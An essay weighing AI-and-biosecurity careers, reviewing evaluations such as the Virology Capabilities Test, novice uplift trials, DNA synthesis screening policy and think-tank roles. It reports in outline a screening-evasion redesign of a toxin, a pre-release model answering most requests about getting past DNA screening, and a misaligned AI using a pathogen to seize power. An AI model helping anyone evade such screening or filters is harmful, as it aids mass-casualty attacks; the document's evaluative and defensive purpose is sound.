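# Specialising in AI and biosecurity: the case for and against it as a career

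## What AIxBio work is and what evidence it rests on

AIxBio is work on the biological risks that artificial intelligence creates or worsens, and on safeguards against them. It is part of biosecurity, the wider effort to prevent, detect and withstand dangerous outbreaks, especially deliberate or engineered ones. People do this work at nonprofit testing groups, policy institutes, universities, AI companies and government bodies. Most of the evidence they debate dates from 2023 or later.

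Many people considering AIxBio as a career choose between problems by comparing their size, their neglectedness (how few people and how little money each receives relative to its size) and their tractability (how much of each one more person or dollar would probably solve). Some give special weight to existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of permanently losing most of humanity's potential. All of this reasoning assumes that AI makes a biological catastrophe more likely. That is partly an empirical question, and the evidence is mixed.

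### Advice and design

AI could help an attacker in two different ways. First, a general chatbot such as ChatGPT or Claude can give advice on what to read, what to buy or why an experiment failed. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) traces this worry to a classroom exercise at MIT in which chatbots, within an hour, named candidate pandemic pathogens and suggested ways of getting hold of them. Later controlled studies eased the worry. OpenAI tested 100 people with and without GPT-4 and found at most a mild, statistically insignificant benefit, and the research institute RAND found no significant difference between attack plans that teams wrote with and without a chatbot.

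A biological AI tool is a model trained on biological data, such as protein or genome sequences, to predict what a sequence will do or to produce new ones. Researchers have used two such models, Evo and Evo 2, to generate complete genomes for viruses that infect bacteria, and 16 of the resulting viruses worked in the laboratory. Chan and colleagues point out that nobody has published the equivalent for a new human pathogen. The more immediate worry concerns DNA synthesis screening, in which companies that make DNA to order check each order and customer. Richard Moulange, who manages AI and biosecurity policy at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR), a think tank, described an example in a 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a career advice nonprofit. A Microsoft team used freely available design tools to alter a known toxin on a computer until screening software missed it. Other software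 predicted that the altered toxin would still function, but the team never made it, so that prediction is untested.

The two kinds of system need different safeguards. A company can filter what its chatbot answers, but many biological tools are openly available online, with no company controlling access to them. In an inventory that Chan and colleagues cite, 61.5% of the tools rated potentially dangerous were fully open-source. The two kinds of system are also becoming harder to separate. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI companies, warns in its brief *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026) that AI agents (chatbots that can plan and run software on their own) may increasingly operate several biological tools in sequence, which would reduce the skill a user needs to get results from them.

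### Four kinds of job

Testers write and run evaluations, which are structured tests of what an AI model can do in areas of biology that someone could misuse. SecureBio, a nonprofit in Boston, is the best-known specialist, and RAND also hires for this work. Other people build safeguards inside the AI companies. They train models to refuse dangerous requests and run separate filters to block what the models fail to refuse.

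SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), which covers OpenAI's flagship model of November 2026, shows how testers and safeguard builders depend on each other. SecureBio got access on October 26 and sent preliminary findings four days later. With OpenAI's outer filters switched off, the model had refused only 2.1% of requests in a test about getting past DNA synthesis screening, while earlier models at the same stage had refused them all. OpenAI supplied a new version that refused every request, and released the model on November 17. The work draws on an unusual mix of people. *2025 in Review* (Mueller and Donoughe, 2026) lists virology, machine learning, software engineering and policy among the backgrounds on SecureBio's AI team, which tripled its headcount in 2025.

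Policy writers decide which threats deserve attention and draft the rules, for instance on DNA synthesis screening or managed access. Managed access means giving a risky tool or dataset only to users whose identity and purpose someone has checked. Government staff do some of the same testing and drafting at bodies such as the UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. They may also see classified information, which Moulange notes includes the best evidence on whether anyone is attempting this sort of attack.

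### The Virology Capabilities Test

For decades, the standard reassurance about bioterrorism was that it requires tacit knowledge, the practical lab skills that textbooks don't contain and that people learn by working alongside someone who has them. SecureBio built the Virology Capabilities Test (VCT) to find out whether AI models had acquired some of this knowledge.

Virologists wrote the test's 322 questions, many of which include an image, and reviewed them over several rounds. A typical question describes an experiment that went wrong and what the researcher did, then lists statements about the cause, several of which may be true. A candidate gets the point only for picking out all the true ones. The questions cover methods with both peaceful and hostile uses but leave out overtly dangerous material. This reflects the field's constant worry about information hazards, which are true information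 whose spread could help someone cause harm.

For the human comparison, SecureBio gave virologists only questions from specialities in which they called themselves expert. Chan and colleagues report published scores of 22.1% for these experts and 43.8% for the best AI model of early 2025, which Moulange gives as about 22% and 45%, rounding the model up slightly. Moulange also reports a score of about 40% for teams of experts. This figure deserves more attention than it gets, because it puts a group of specialists almost level with the model.

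Models' scores have kept rising. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 52.0% when SecureBio tested it in April 2026, higher than every individual expert who had taken the test, and SecureBio's *GPT-5.6 Sol Pre-Release Testing Report* gives about 54% for that summer's model. GPT-6.2 Astra reached about 61% in the autumn, roughly three points above GPT-6 Astra. SecureBio now puts the expert baseline at 21.6%. GPT-6.2 Astra also scored about 61% on a revised version of the test that SecureBio designed to resist shortcuts, so clever guessing probably doesn't explain the result.

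Moulange goes too far in reading the expert score as showing that virologists could not do four in five of the things in their own field. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) report in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* that expert baselines on question sets like this one allowed 15 to 30 minutes a question, no help from colleagues, and no credit for a partly right answer. A virologist with a failed experiment has days to work on it and stored samples to check. The comparison between experts and models still stands, because the models were marked the same way, and it shows that the models are very good at this kind of question.

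### What happened when novices tried

The next step is to measure uplift, meaning how much better a person performs a task with an AI model than without it. Two studies from February 2026 measured uplift in beginners, and their results look contradictory at first.

Zhang and colleagues, from the data company Scale AI and SecureBio, ran their study entirely on computers. They gave 57 novices problems from eight sets, including VCT, with up to 13 hours for the hardest. Participants who could use chatbots were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and they beat experts on three of the four sets that had an expert comparison. The chatbots often did better still when working alone, which suggests that participants didn't get the most out of them. The results for each set rest on fewer people than the total of 57 implies, because only ten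 people did all six question-and-answer sets and the other 47 typically did one computing task each.

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes an experiment in a real laboratory. The research group, Active Site, recruited 153 people with little or no bench experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned them to use either chatbots and the internet or the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked through five tasks that together imitated making a virus from its genetic sequence, using a harmless stand-in. They started by measuring liquids, then went on to growing cells, assembling DNA, producing the virus and measuring genetic material. They were trained only in safety and, beforehand, in how to use a chatbot.

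Only four of the 77 people with chatbots (5.2%) and five of the 76 without (6.6%) finished the three core tasks. The chatbot group did somewhat better at growing cells (68.8% against 55.3%) and got further through nearly every intermediate step. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that chatbots gave a 1.4-fold benefit on a typical task, with a plausible range from 0.74 (a slight hindrance) to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource.

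The trial could easily have missed a benefit from chatbots. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% and 40%, but so few participants finished that the trial had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The result does make a very large effect unlikely, at least for beginners using the models of the time (Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5, OpenAI's o3 and, for the last two weeks, GPT-5), which are now about a year and a half old.

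The reason the chatbots helped so little matters more for the future than the headline number. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak, Admans and Sanders, 2026), a joint SecureBio and RAND reanalysis, went through the chatbot group's transcripts and notebooks for the DNA assembly task. In their last attempt, 27 people had used a wrong combination of DNA pieces and four more a wrong method, often after bad advice from the chatbot. Of the 29 others, who could have succeeded at the bench, 12 (41%) did. The original count made poor lab technique look like a bigger problem, because it had 56 people choosing the right pieces and only 12 finishing.

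SecureBio has a stake in this argument, and nobody can know how the other 31 would have fared with good advice. But the next model can fix bad advice much more easily than unsteady pipetting, and Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes, so the trial's null result will probably soon be out of date.

### Why a score is not a risk

Stephen Turner, a data scientist at the University of Virginia with about 15 years in and around biodefence, examines what the evaluations measure and how far those measurements are from an estimate of real-world risk in his review of the field, *AI Biosecurity Benchmarks and Real-World Risk* (2026).

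A VCT result is a long way from an estimate of risk, which has to combine how many people want to cause a mass-casualty outbreak, how likely an attempt is to survive each stage, and how bad the outcome would be. VCT bears on only part of the second. Suppose, with invented numbers, that an attack has five hard stages, and that AI raises the odds of passing one of them from 20% to 60% while the other four stay at 10% each. The chance of success triples, but only from 2 in 100,000 to 6 in 100,000. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), which gives a new model's results on the text-only part of VCT, describes the test as measuring relevant virology knowledge, not the ability to carry out misuse from end to end.

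Experts wrote the VCT questions in expert language, with the relevant facts already picked out. Hong and colleagues suggest that a beginner often can't frame such a question or notice when the answer is wrong. GPT-6.2 Astra's 61% also covers only the questions it agreed to answer, and it was measured with the model's biological filters off, while the public gets a version with the filters on.

The tests still have some value, and AI companies rely on them heavily. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that automatically graded question sets made up about 40% of Anthropic's biological evaluations, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. A RAND study, *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026), concludes that many test tasks no longer distinguish between models, and that recent gains are concentrated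 in the hard tasks that researchers think matter most for real risk. Newer tests are designed to be closer to actual biological work. *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card* (Turner, 2026) describes one in which a model predicts the outcomes of unpublished experiments and another in which it runs a simulated laboratory.

Estimates of the overall probability rest only on judgement. Moulange put the chance of an AI-enabled viral pandemic in 2026 at 1% to 2%, and cited a panel of specialists whose forecast was in the same range.

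### Who gains most

Specialists disagree about whether AI, if it does help, would most help lone beginners, skilled individuals and small groups, or states.

Most AI companies built their safety rules around beginners. Beginners are so numerous that a small increase in each one's chance of success could add up. Zhang and colleagues take this view when they write that the pool of people with enough rare knowledge to attempt misuse is growing. Moulange thinks the companies settled on beginners partly because undergraduates are cheap to study. In 2024, Moulange and colleagues at CLTR predicted that people or groups in the middle, with real training and some resources, would gain most. On this view, novices fail with or without help, and the most capable programmes already have the expertise. Similarly, coding assistants help engineers more than they help people who have never written a program.

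The evidence since then leans towards the middle, though Moulange is assessing his own prediction. He cites small trials that Anthropic ran with PhD-level participants. A model from early 2025 gave them no clear benefit, but Claude Opus 4.5, at the end of that year, gave them a large one, close to the danger threshold Anthropic had set in advance. SecureBio's testers reached a similar view of GPT-5.5 from about 22 hours of conversation with it. They concluded that its tendency to discuss concepts while withholding practical detail probably limits novices but may still help experienced people to plan.

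For a state, a small relative gain from AI can be a large absolute one. Chan and colleagues observe that even a modest improvement could matter more to a programme that already has specialists, private data and automated laboratories. States also differ in capability. Moulange worries about North Korea, which, according to the US State Department's public account, can't yet do everything the most advanced programmes could. Almost nobody other than states could carry out the hardest projects. Moulange treats mirror bacteria, hypothetical organisms built from mirror images of life's normal molecules, as an extinction-level threat, and only a state or a top academic laboratory would be close enough to creating them for AI to make the difference.

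A person choosing a job in this field is therefore implicitly judging who poses the main danger. If it is beginners, then refusals and filters inside AI companies prevent much of the harm, and tests on undergraduates measure the right thing. If trained people gain most from AI, the field needs evaluations with PhD-level participants, which are slow and expensive. It also needs managed access and better DNA synthesis screening, because a capable biologist can give a legitimate-sounding reason for almost any question. A chatbot's filter does very little against a state with its own scientists and models. The remaining options there are intelligence work, arms control, and physical defences such as respirators and air cleaning, which work against any pathogen, whoever made it.

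## What the work looks like at RAND, NTI, CLTR and IFP

Policy institutes, including RAND, the Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI), the Centre for Long-Term Resilience (CLTR) and the Institute for Progress (IFP), do much of the public work on managed access and DNA synthesis screening. The main attraction of working at any of these four is the chance to change what a government or company does. We can partly check how often that happens, because the US and the UK have both acted on synthesis screening in the past few years.

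### RAND

RAND's Center on AI, Security, and Technology (CAST) has more than 75 people, according to RAND's job advertisement *AI / Bio Research Project Manager for CAST (Term)*. Only some work on biology, since the centre also covers computer chips, energy and the security of AI companies. Its AIxBio team studies what chatbots and biological AI tools can do and how to prevent their misuse. The centre and METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, jointly run Canary, an initiative on risk evaluation and biosecurity. RAND describes much of the centre's research as self-initiated and paid for by donors. This gives researchers freedom to choose their questions, but often no official has asked for the research.

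RAND's advertisement for a "Biosecurity Research Resident" illustrates the senior evaluation work. The resident works out threat models, meaning accounts of how an attacker might cause harm and where they would probably get stuck, then designs tests of whether AI helps at those points and explains the results to policymakers. The job includes managing more than five people and over $10 million in funding. RAND offers $141,800 to $267,100 and asks for a PhD with three years' relevant experience, a master's with six or a bachelor's with eight. It prefers candidates who can get a US security clearance but doesn't require this. The post lasts two years, with a possible third.

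The project manager job at RAND paid $75,700 to $156,500 and required no biology. RAND wanted a bachelor's degree in business, public policy or a similar field, plus four years in operations, though it strongly preferred some background or interest in the subject. The vacancy has closed.

Jeffrey Lee, according to RAND's profile, earned a doctorate in molecular biology at Princeton, held a science diplomacy fellowship on the international governance of AIxBio, and then held a technology policy fellowship at RAND. Lee now designs biological evaluations there.

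In January 2026 the centre and its partner organisation, Helena, brought 22 people to Washington for a two-day workshop to devise safeguards. Small teams each took one part of the problem, such as model capabilities or supply chains, then proposed measures and outlined roughly who would carry them out and how they might fail (Attal-Juncqua, Tarangelo and colleagues, 2026, *Building Resilience Against Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Biological Threats*). No government or company appears to have credited a decision to the workshop.

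There is clearer evidence that other RAND work had influence. In November 2026, Sentinel Bio, which funds a lot of work in this field, explained changes to its strategy in *Our work to secure the bioscience supply chain* (Monrad, Janika and Tessa, 2026). The piece cites one RAND report for the point that AI agents may make many screening methods inadequate without further fixes, and another when explaining a new programme on other parts of the supply chain, such as contract laboratories. The citations don't prove that either report changed anyone's mind, but a funder's account of why it is moving money is better evidence of influence than most think tank reports get.

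RAND may also have influence through its former staff. Its advertisement lists alumni at the National Security Council, the UK AI Security Institute, OpenAI and Google DeepMind, where some of them probably now make the decisions they used to write about.

The centre is also building "AI analysts" to do its own research "at machine speed and scale", though it is unclear how far this work has got. These could probably take over much of the work of junior researchers, who spend much of their time finding sources, compiling tables and writing first drafts, all of which a senior colleague can check fairly quickly. Something similar has already happened in DNA synthesis screening. The Institute for Progress' *How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain* (2026) cites a study in which AI-assisted checks on customers cost $1.18 each, against $14.04 for a human reviewer, and were at least as accurate. The reviewer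 looked up publications, affiliations and sanctions lists, which is close to what a research assistant does.

The resident's duties (choosing threat models, managing people, briefing officials) are harder to automate, but people usually learn them by first spending a few years on the junior tasks. If RAND's project works, the centre will probably want fewer people to gather material and more who can judge it from their first day. That would favour applicants who already know some virology or have worked in government.

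### NTI

NTI's biology programme is much smaller. It had a team of nine, according to an advertisement for its vice president in the newsletter *GCBR Organization Updates, October 2025* (Tessa and Anemone, 2025). The team brings experts together, writes proposals and endorses legislation, and outside consultants do some of the writing. Sarah Carter, first author of NTI's managed access framework, works at a science policy consultancy, and Teran wrote NTI's spring review of new biological tools, *AIxBio Horizon Scan* (2026), while at another. This arrangement suits people who already have a reputation but offers very little to beginners.

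NTI also runs the AIxBio Global Forum, which first met in 2024 and has more than 25 members. NTI's *AIxBio Global Forum* page names people from Google DeepMind, the DNA manufacturer Twist Bioscience, Tianjin University and RAND, among others. One working group deals with biological design tools and another with forecasting and evaluations. The forum's main public product so far is a 2025 statement in which more than 35 experts asked governments, companies and funders to put safeguards on the technology.

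*A Framework for Managed Access to Biological AI Tools* (Carter and Butchello, 2026) sets out what a developer should do before releasing a tool.

The developer starts by placing the tool on a four-level risk scale. To do this, they go through a list of ways someone could misuse that type of tool, then check for features that raise the risk: training on new laboratory data that nobody else has, the ability to produce designs unlike anything in nature, or the ability to work across many organisms.

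The checks also depend on how the developer releases the model. A developer who releases the full model hands over its code, training data and weights (the numbers a model learns in training). Anyone who has these can remove the safeguards, and the developer can never take the model back. The alternative is an API, an interface through which users send requests to a model that stays on the developer's computers. The developer can then watch for odd patterns and refuse requests, so Carter and Butchello let a developer who uses an API apply the checks for the level below.

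| Risk level | Example of a tool | Who may have the full model | Who may use it through an API |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (very low) | Predicts whether proteins will interact | Anyone | Anyone |
| 2 (low) | General protein or genome model, not tested in a laboratory | Identified, legitimate users | Anyone |
| 3 (medium) | Designs variants of a virus used to deliver gene therapy | The same, with a reason to use it | Identified, legitimate users |
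| 4 (high) | Trained on genomes of dangerous pathogens and validated with new laboratory data | The same, with a specific project that needs it | The same, with a reason to use it |

The last step is to check the users. For the lightest check, the developer confirms an email address or phone number and an affiliation with a suitable institution or group. When access requires a reason, users also have to prove their identity, for instance on a video call or with a government document, and show that they belong to the scientific community, usually through publications or conferences. When access is for a specific project, the developer looks at grant papers and the institution's oversight, and contacts a second person there who knows the plans. DNA companies often go further with their riskiest orders.

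The framework's weakest part is its first step. There is no agreed method for assigning risk levels, so two careful developers could rate the same tool differently. The framework is also hard to apply, because a university laboratory with high staff turnover will struggle to keep up checks for years, and many journals and funders require open release. Several of the scientists Carter and Butchello interviewed worried that tests of legitimacy favour rich, established institutions.

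No developer or government appears to have adopted the framework, which is voluntary. Some developers were doing similar things before it existed. Google DeepMind, for example, lets anyone use a version of AlphaFold 3, its protein structure model, through an API but gives the weights only to academic and other noncommercial users. CEPI, an international partnership that develops vaccines, comes closest to following the framework because it has committed to a managed access platform for its own tools. But CEPI and Sentinel Bio announced their partnership on this in September 2025, four months before NTI published. A month after publication, Yassif wrote in an article for NTI that the next steps were to define the risk tiers clearly and build a demonstration platform with partners, so the framework was still some way from being ready for developers to apply.

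There is plenty of room for this work. Transformer's *AI and synthetic DNA could be a lethal combination* reports that only 3% of biological design tools had any safety measures in 2025. Nextgov's *White House’s new high-risk life sciences policy calls for monitoring AI dangers* (2026) covers a policy on high-risk life sciences research that the White House issued in July 2026. The policy called for monitoring AI dangers, which is a much weaker measure than checking who uses a tool.

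### CLTR

CLTR's Biosecurity Policy Unit works mostly with the British government. Its staff brief officials, run workshops for them and respond to parliamentary inquiries. The people named in its public work have titles such as senior biosecurity policy adviser or AI-biosecurity policy manager, and at least two hold doctorates. Someone in such a post needs to know enough biology to be credible and have the patience to spend months on the details of a consultation.

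CLTR's best-known AIxBio product is the Global Risk Index for AI-enabled Biological Tools, published jointly with RAND Europe in September 2025. Its lead author, Toby Webster, worked on the security of biological AI models at RAND Europe and has since moved to Sentinel Bio, according to MATS's *Sentinel Bio* page. The index rates tools on what they could do if misused, how easily people can get them and how mature the technology is, and it puts 13 tools in its high category. Chan and colleagues report that 61.5% of potentially dangerous tools are fully open-source. That percentage matches eight out of 13, so it probably comes from the index and describes only those 13 tools.

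NTI has made the most visible use of the index. Carter and Butchello adapted its eight tool categories for their list of misuse scenarios and referred developers to it for more detailed guidance. This influence is limited to another think tank's proposal, which hasn't yet changed what any developer does.

CLTR has had more success getting attention for its work on DNA synthesis screening. In December 2025 it published a cost-benefit analysis, which the Institute for Progress credits to both CLTR and RAND Europe. The analysis found that mandatory screening in the UK would bring £3.50 in benefits for every £1 spent, a net gain of £150 million a year over 20 years. Such estimates depend heavily on how likely an engineered pandemic is judged to be. Two months later, Franz, Hovde and Weathers (2026) used the analysis in *Competitive Compliance* to argue for mandatory screening in the US, where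 they expected broadly similar results.

### IFP

IFP is a generalist think tank that wants faster scientific, technological and industrial progress. It also works on immigration, infrastructure and how governments fund science, and much of its recent biotechnology output is about speeding up clinical trials. 80,000 Hours' undated *Institute for Progress* page lists no open roles.

The Institute for Progress (IFP) profile *Olivia Scharfman* describes a Biotechnology Fellow who covers both biosecurity and biotechnology innovation, and also does biosecurity strategy for BlueDot Impact. Scharfman has a bachelor's degree in molecular biophysics and biochemistry, co-founded a biotechnology company and worked as an investor. This background is very different from Lee's at RAND, and it suits a think tank that has to persuade people who like technology.

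*How to Secure the DNA Supply Chain*, IFP's main AIxBio publication, was written largely by people outside IFP. Joshua Monrad, a co-founder of Sentinel Bio, co-wrote it, and Sentinel treats the guide as its own strategy. Sentinel also paid for NTI's framework, has a seat on NTI's forum and now employs Webster. When these institutes agree, they are therefore not offering four independent opinions. For a job seeker, a good reputation at one of them probably carries over to the rest, and a bad one may too.

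The guide's argument rests on a model of an attacker who tries to buy dangerous DNA. The model covers whether the attacker risks an order, which supplier they choose, how likely they are to be caught, and whether they try again. In the model, raising the share of suppliers that screen from 10% to 20% achieves almost nothing, because the attacker can go elsewhere. The benefit climbs quickly once coverage passes 50% to 60%, so the guide's target is more than 80% by 2030. The result depends on attackers not knowing which suppliers screen, and on how easily the prospect of an investigation deters them. There is no record of anyone building a biological weapon from synthetic DNA, so the modellers had no past cases to check this against.

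The guide also makes the strongest claim in the field that the work is neglected. It counts fewer than 50 people worldwide working full-time on the security of DNA synthesis, and none on securing benchtop machines that print DNA inside a laboratory, and it says the total should grow fivefold. The people who made the count want to recruit, but Monrad and colleagues repeated the point about benchtop machines in November, along with an invitation to apply.

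### What changed the rules on DNA synthesis

On November 5, 2026, the White House issued a national policy on DNA synthesis screening. NTI's *New U.S. DNA screening policy covers federal grantees. What about everyone else?* sets out the terms. Anyone who receives federal money for life sciences research will have to buy synthetic DNA, and the machines that make it, from approved suppliers. The suppliers must screen every order of 50 or more nucleotides (the units that make up DNA) with software that the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) has verified. They must also check customers, report flagged orders and keep records for at least eight years. Violators can lose federal funding for up to five years. The policy takes full effect in October 2027 and replaces a 2024 framework that relied mainly on suppliers vouching for themselves.

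It leaves out privately funded laboratories and companies, and a later president can rewrite it. Drew Endy of Stanford called the change real progress but was unsure whether NIST would get the money to do its part (quoted in 王, 2026, *美国出台监管合成DNA的新规定*).

All four institutes had published on screening or campaigned for it, but the dates are a reason to be cautious about crediting them with the policy. An executive order had required the policy by August 2025. IFP's guide and the open letter it organised with the Foundation for American Innovation, another think tank, both came out in June 2026, so they may have hurried the White House along but can't have given it the idea. A white paper for IFP in February 2023 did come before the 2024 framework, but DNA companies had been screening voluntarily since at least 2009.

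The policy also goes against IFP's advice on one point. The guide warns against publishing lists of suppliers that screen, because attackers would learn which ones to avoid. But the health department will maintain a public list of approved suppliers, according to CITI Program's *National Policy for Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening* (2026). A purchasing rule would be hard to run without one, and perhaps officials weighed the objection and rejected it. This is one of the few cases where a think tank's request was specific enough to check against what the government did.

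In accounts of where the momentum came from, the institutes play a modest part at most. Hopkins (2026), in *Nucleic acid synthesis screening at an inflection point*, attributes the momentum to security worries in both parties, industry support and a series of biosecurity incidents. The industry had its own reasons for that support, since companies that screen bear costs that less careful competitors avoid. *The Evolution of the United States Nucleic Acid Screening Policies* (Epstein, Williams and Sharkey, 2026), a history that RAND posted on its site, describes a series of reactive steps by the federal government and private bodies.

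The June letter asked Congress to make screening mandatory for everyone before the session ended. FAI's *In Support of Mandatory Nucleic Acid Synthesis Screening and Recordkeeping* (2026) lists the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind among the signatories. Getting them to sign alongside DNA manufacturers was an achievement, and IFP deserves some of the credit. But neither the bill that Senators Tom Cotton and Amy Klobuchar introduced in January nor its House counterpart has become law. NTI, which endorsed the Senate bill, now hopes for a combined version early in the next Congress.

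The record of contact is much better in Britain. In October 2023 CLTR ran a workshop for the science ministry, DSIT, on the difficulties of screening, and the government published its screening guidance a year later. According to Parallel Parliament's *Genetics* (2026), a minister, Lord Vallance, told Parliament in February 2026 that DSIT regularly engages CLTR, has it on an advisory panel and had invited it to present the cost-benefit analysis. RAND Europe has also worked with DSIT, running a survey on how the guidance is being put into practice.

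None of this shows that officials would have decided differently without CLTR. The government's 2023 strategy had already committed it to preventing the misuse of engineering biology, and the workshop was about how to carry out screening, so CLTR probably influenced the details. The guidance is still voluntary. By August 2026 ministers were considering legislation, with compulsory screening as one option, according to The Star's *UK plans safeguards to stop terrorists using AI for bioweapons* (2026). If they legislate, CLTR will have a better claim than RAND, NTI or IFP to have influenced a specific law, because it gave the responsible department a costed case for compulsory screening.

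A small share of the credit could still be a lot per person. If fewer than 50 people work on this full-time and together they brought the American policy forward by even a few months, each of them did more than most policy researchers do in a career. The policy also has effects outside the US. The IFP guide mentions a German supplier that started using better screening software because its customers wanted to qualify for American research grants. But companies, senators and two administrations supported the policy's main elements, and someone joining now would mostly work on what is left, such as benchtop machines, the bills in Congress and the standards NIST has to write.

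## Whether to choose AIxBio over AI safety or physical defences

People who could get a job in AIxBio could often get one in another part of biosecurity or in AI safety, which tries to keep advanced AI systems under human control and limit the harm they do. 80,000 Hours recommends biosecurity careers but ranks biosecurity below AI safety as a problem. Its *Pandemic prevention and biosecurity* says this is because biological catastrophes are less likely to be truly existential and AI will probably do more to shape the long-term future.

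In biosecurity's favour, 80,000 Hours counts it among the most tractable problems on its list and thinks the argument for it is much less speculative. Pandemics have already killed tens of millions of people, and experts broadly agree on several remedies, such as stockpiling masks. This is good evidence about pandemics in general, but much weaker evidence about one that could end civilisation, which has never happened. Another attraction 80,000 Hours lists is that biosecurity doesn't have to involve AI, so a reader could follow its advice in full and never consider AIxBio.

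### Cotra's advice to generalists

Ajeya Cotra (2025), in *Ajeya's Quick takes*, advised many of the generalists working on AI (people good at operations, analysis, writing and generally getting things done) to move to biosecurity. Cotra, who worked at the grantmaker now called Coefficient Giving, considered AI the far bigger problem, putting the existential risk from AI at about 20–30% and from biology at about 1–3%. But biosecurity was more neglected and had plenty of straightforward work that could remove much of the risk. Cotra's examples were pathogen detection, stockpiles of protective equipment and sterilisation technology, none of which is AIxBio.

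Julian Hazell agreed in *julianhazell's quick takes*, though neither he nor Cotra claimed to have thought about it deeply. Cotra also partly deferred on the size of the biological risk to Andrew Snyder-Beattie, a colleague who runs the grantmaker's biosecurity programme.

Eli Lifland, an AI forecaster, asked what the 1–3% covered. Cotra guessed that it included people using AI to make worse weapons, but not a misaligned AI (one pursuing goals its makers didn't intend) using a pathogen to seize power. Pandemic defences would help in that case too, so the comparison slightly understates the value of biosecurity work. Lifland also objected that percentages of existential risk leave out other reasons to work on AI, such as preventing AI-enabled coups or making a good future better. Cotra agreed that anyone who wants to do that work and is good at it has a stronger reason to stay. But most generalists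 in AI safety were working on AI takeover and ordinary misuse, where Cotra thought the comparison was fair.

David Thorstad, a philosopher, doubted the biological risk estimate. Thorstad saw little evidence of existential risk from biology and had struggled to get anyone to explain what they were worried about. Snyder-Beattie's answer was mirror bacteria. In an August 2025 interview with Robert Wiblin of 80,000 Hours, Snyder-Beattie put the chance of catastrophe if someone released them tomorrow at more than 10%, though probably not above 80%. This is a specific threat of the kind Thorstad had asked about, but nobody can make mirror bacteria yet, and the chance that somebody will has to be estimated separately.

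Older models of the risk give much lower numbers. Gregory Lewis's 2020 report for 80,000 Hours, *Reducing global catastrophic biological risks*, includes several from a 2017 paper that Snyder-Beattie co-wrote. The highest put the chance of extinction at 0.014% per century, less than a seventieth of the low end of the 1–3% range. The models extrapolate a very long way from past wars, terrorist attacks and laboratory accidents, and Lewis thought their estimates might be too low because they leave out advances in biotechnology. In a 2008 survey of experts, the median estimate of the chance of extinction from an engineered pandemic by 2100 was 2%, but Lewis gave the survey little weight. The 1–3% is therefore better read as an informed person's judgement than as a result of these models.

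### Risk per worker

Even if Cotra's figures are right, the advice depends on how many people already work on each problem. Chris Bakerlee, who works on Snyder-Beattie's team, counted about 160 people in 2026 whose full-time job is to reduce existential biological risk.

Cotra's midpoints are 25% for AI and 2% for biology, so the risk from AI is 12.5 times as large. Risk per worker is then equal if AI safety has 12.5 times as many people, or 2,000. That number drops to about 1,070 with the figures most favourable to biology (20% and 3%) and rises to 4,800 with those most favourable to AI (30% and 1%).

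The number of AI safety workers is uncertain enough to change which field is the better choice. Known AI safety organisations had about 1,100 full-time equivalent staff in September 2025, roughly 600 of them in technical work. If the total has since grown by about a fifth a year, it is now around 1,400. *How AI could create the world's biggest problems* (Qureshi, 2026) gives 80,000 Hours' estimate that "only a few thousand" people work on the most important challenges from AI. The table shows how much an extra person would have to achieve in biosecurity, as a multiple of what they would achieve in AI safety, for the two choices to be equally good. Where the figure is below 1, biosecurity is the better choice even if its problems are somewhat harder to solve.

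| Existential risk from AI and from biology | 1,100 AI safety workers | 1,400 | 3,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% and 3% | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.4 |
| 25% and 2% | 1.8 | 1.4 | 0.7 |
| 30% and 1% | 4.4 | 3.4 | 1.6 |

The lower headcounts are probably the fairer comparison. Bakerlee left out people for whom biosecurity is only part of the job and people whose work helps but isn't aimed at the worst cases. The count of a few thousand people in AI safety is much looser, and a similarly loose count for biosecurity would include many of the thousands of people who work on pandemics in general. The total of 1,100 is still somewhat low, since it includes only about 100 people at OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind combined. Olson (2026), in *Anthropic, OpenAI Talk Safety. Headcounts Don’t*, estimated that the leading companies' safety staff might fit on one transatlantic flight, which suggests a few hundred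 people.

On Cotra's midpoints, an extra person probably has to achieve between the same amount and twice as much in biosecurity as in AI safety, which is a modest requirement. If the older models are nearer the truth, the requirement becomes impossible to meet. With a biological risk of 0.014%, AI safety would need about 286,000 workers before the two fields were level.

Biosecurity is also becoming less neglected. In August 2025 Snyder-Beattie thought fewer than 100 people worked full-time on the worst biological cases. With 100 people, the break-even number is 1,250 rather than 2,000. Some of the difference between 100 and 160 may reflect different counting methods, but each new recruit slightly weakens the case for the next.

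The ratio is crude in other ways. It divides the whole risk equally among the people working on it, but the value of one more person depends heavily on who they are. It also ignores money, and it ignores pandemics that kill millions without threatening civilisation. Snyder-Beattie cites an estimate from the Center for Global Development, a think tank, that there is about a 50% chance of a pandemic at least as bad as COVID-19 within 25 years. Better masks and earlier detection would help in such a pandemic whatever its cause, but chatbot filters wouldn't help if the virus had spread naturally from animals.

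The case that biosecurity is unusually tractable also rests mostly on equipment. Snyder-Beattie thinks reusable rubber respirators could cost as little as $10 each, last 20 years in storage and cut the wearer's exposure by a factor of 100. At that price, donors could spend about $300 million on 30 million respirators, enough for the people who have to go out during a catastrophe. In the summer of 2025 the grantmaker was still looking for someone to run a nonprofit that would stockpile them. By 2026 one of its grantees, ProEquip, was working on a stockpile for essential workers in the United States. It's hard to find anything in AIxBio that has such a clear price and depends so little on government decisions, so the case for tractability doesn't automatically extend to AIxBio.

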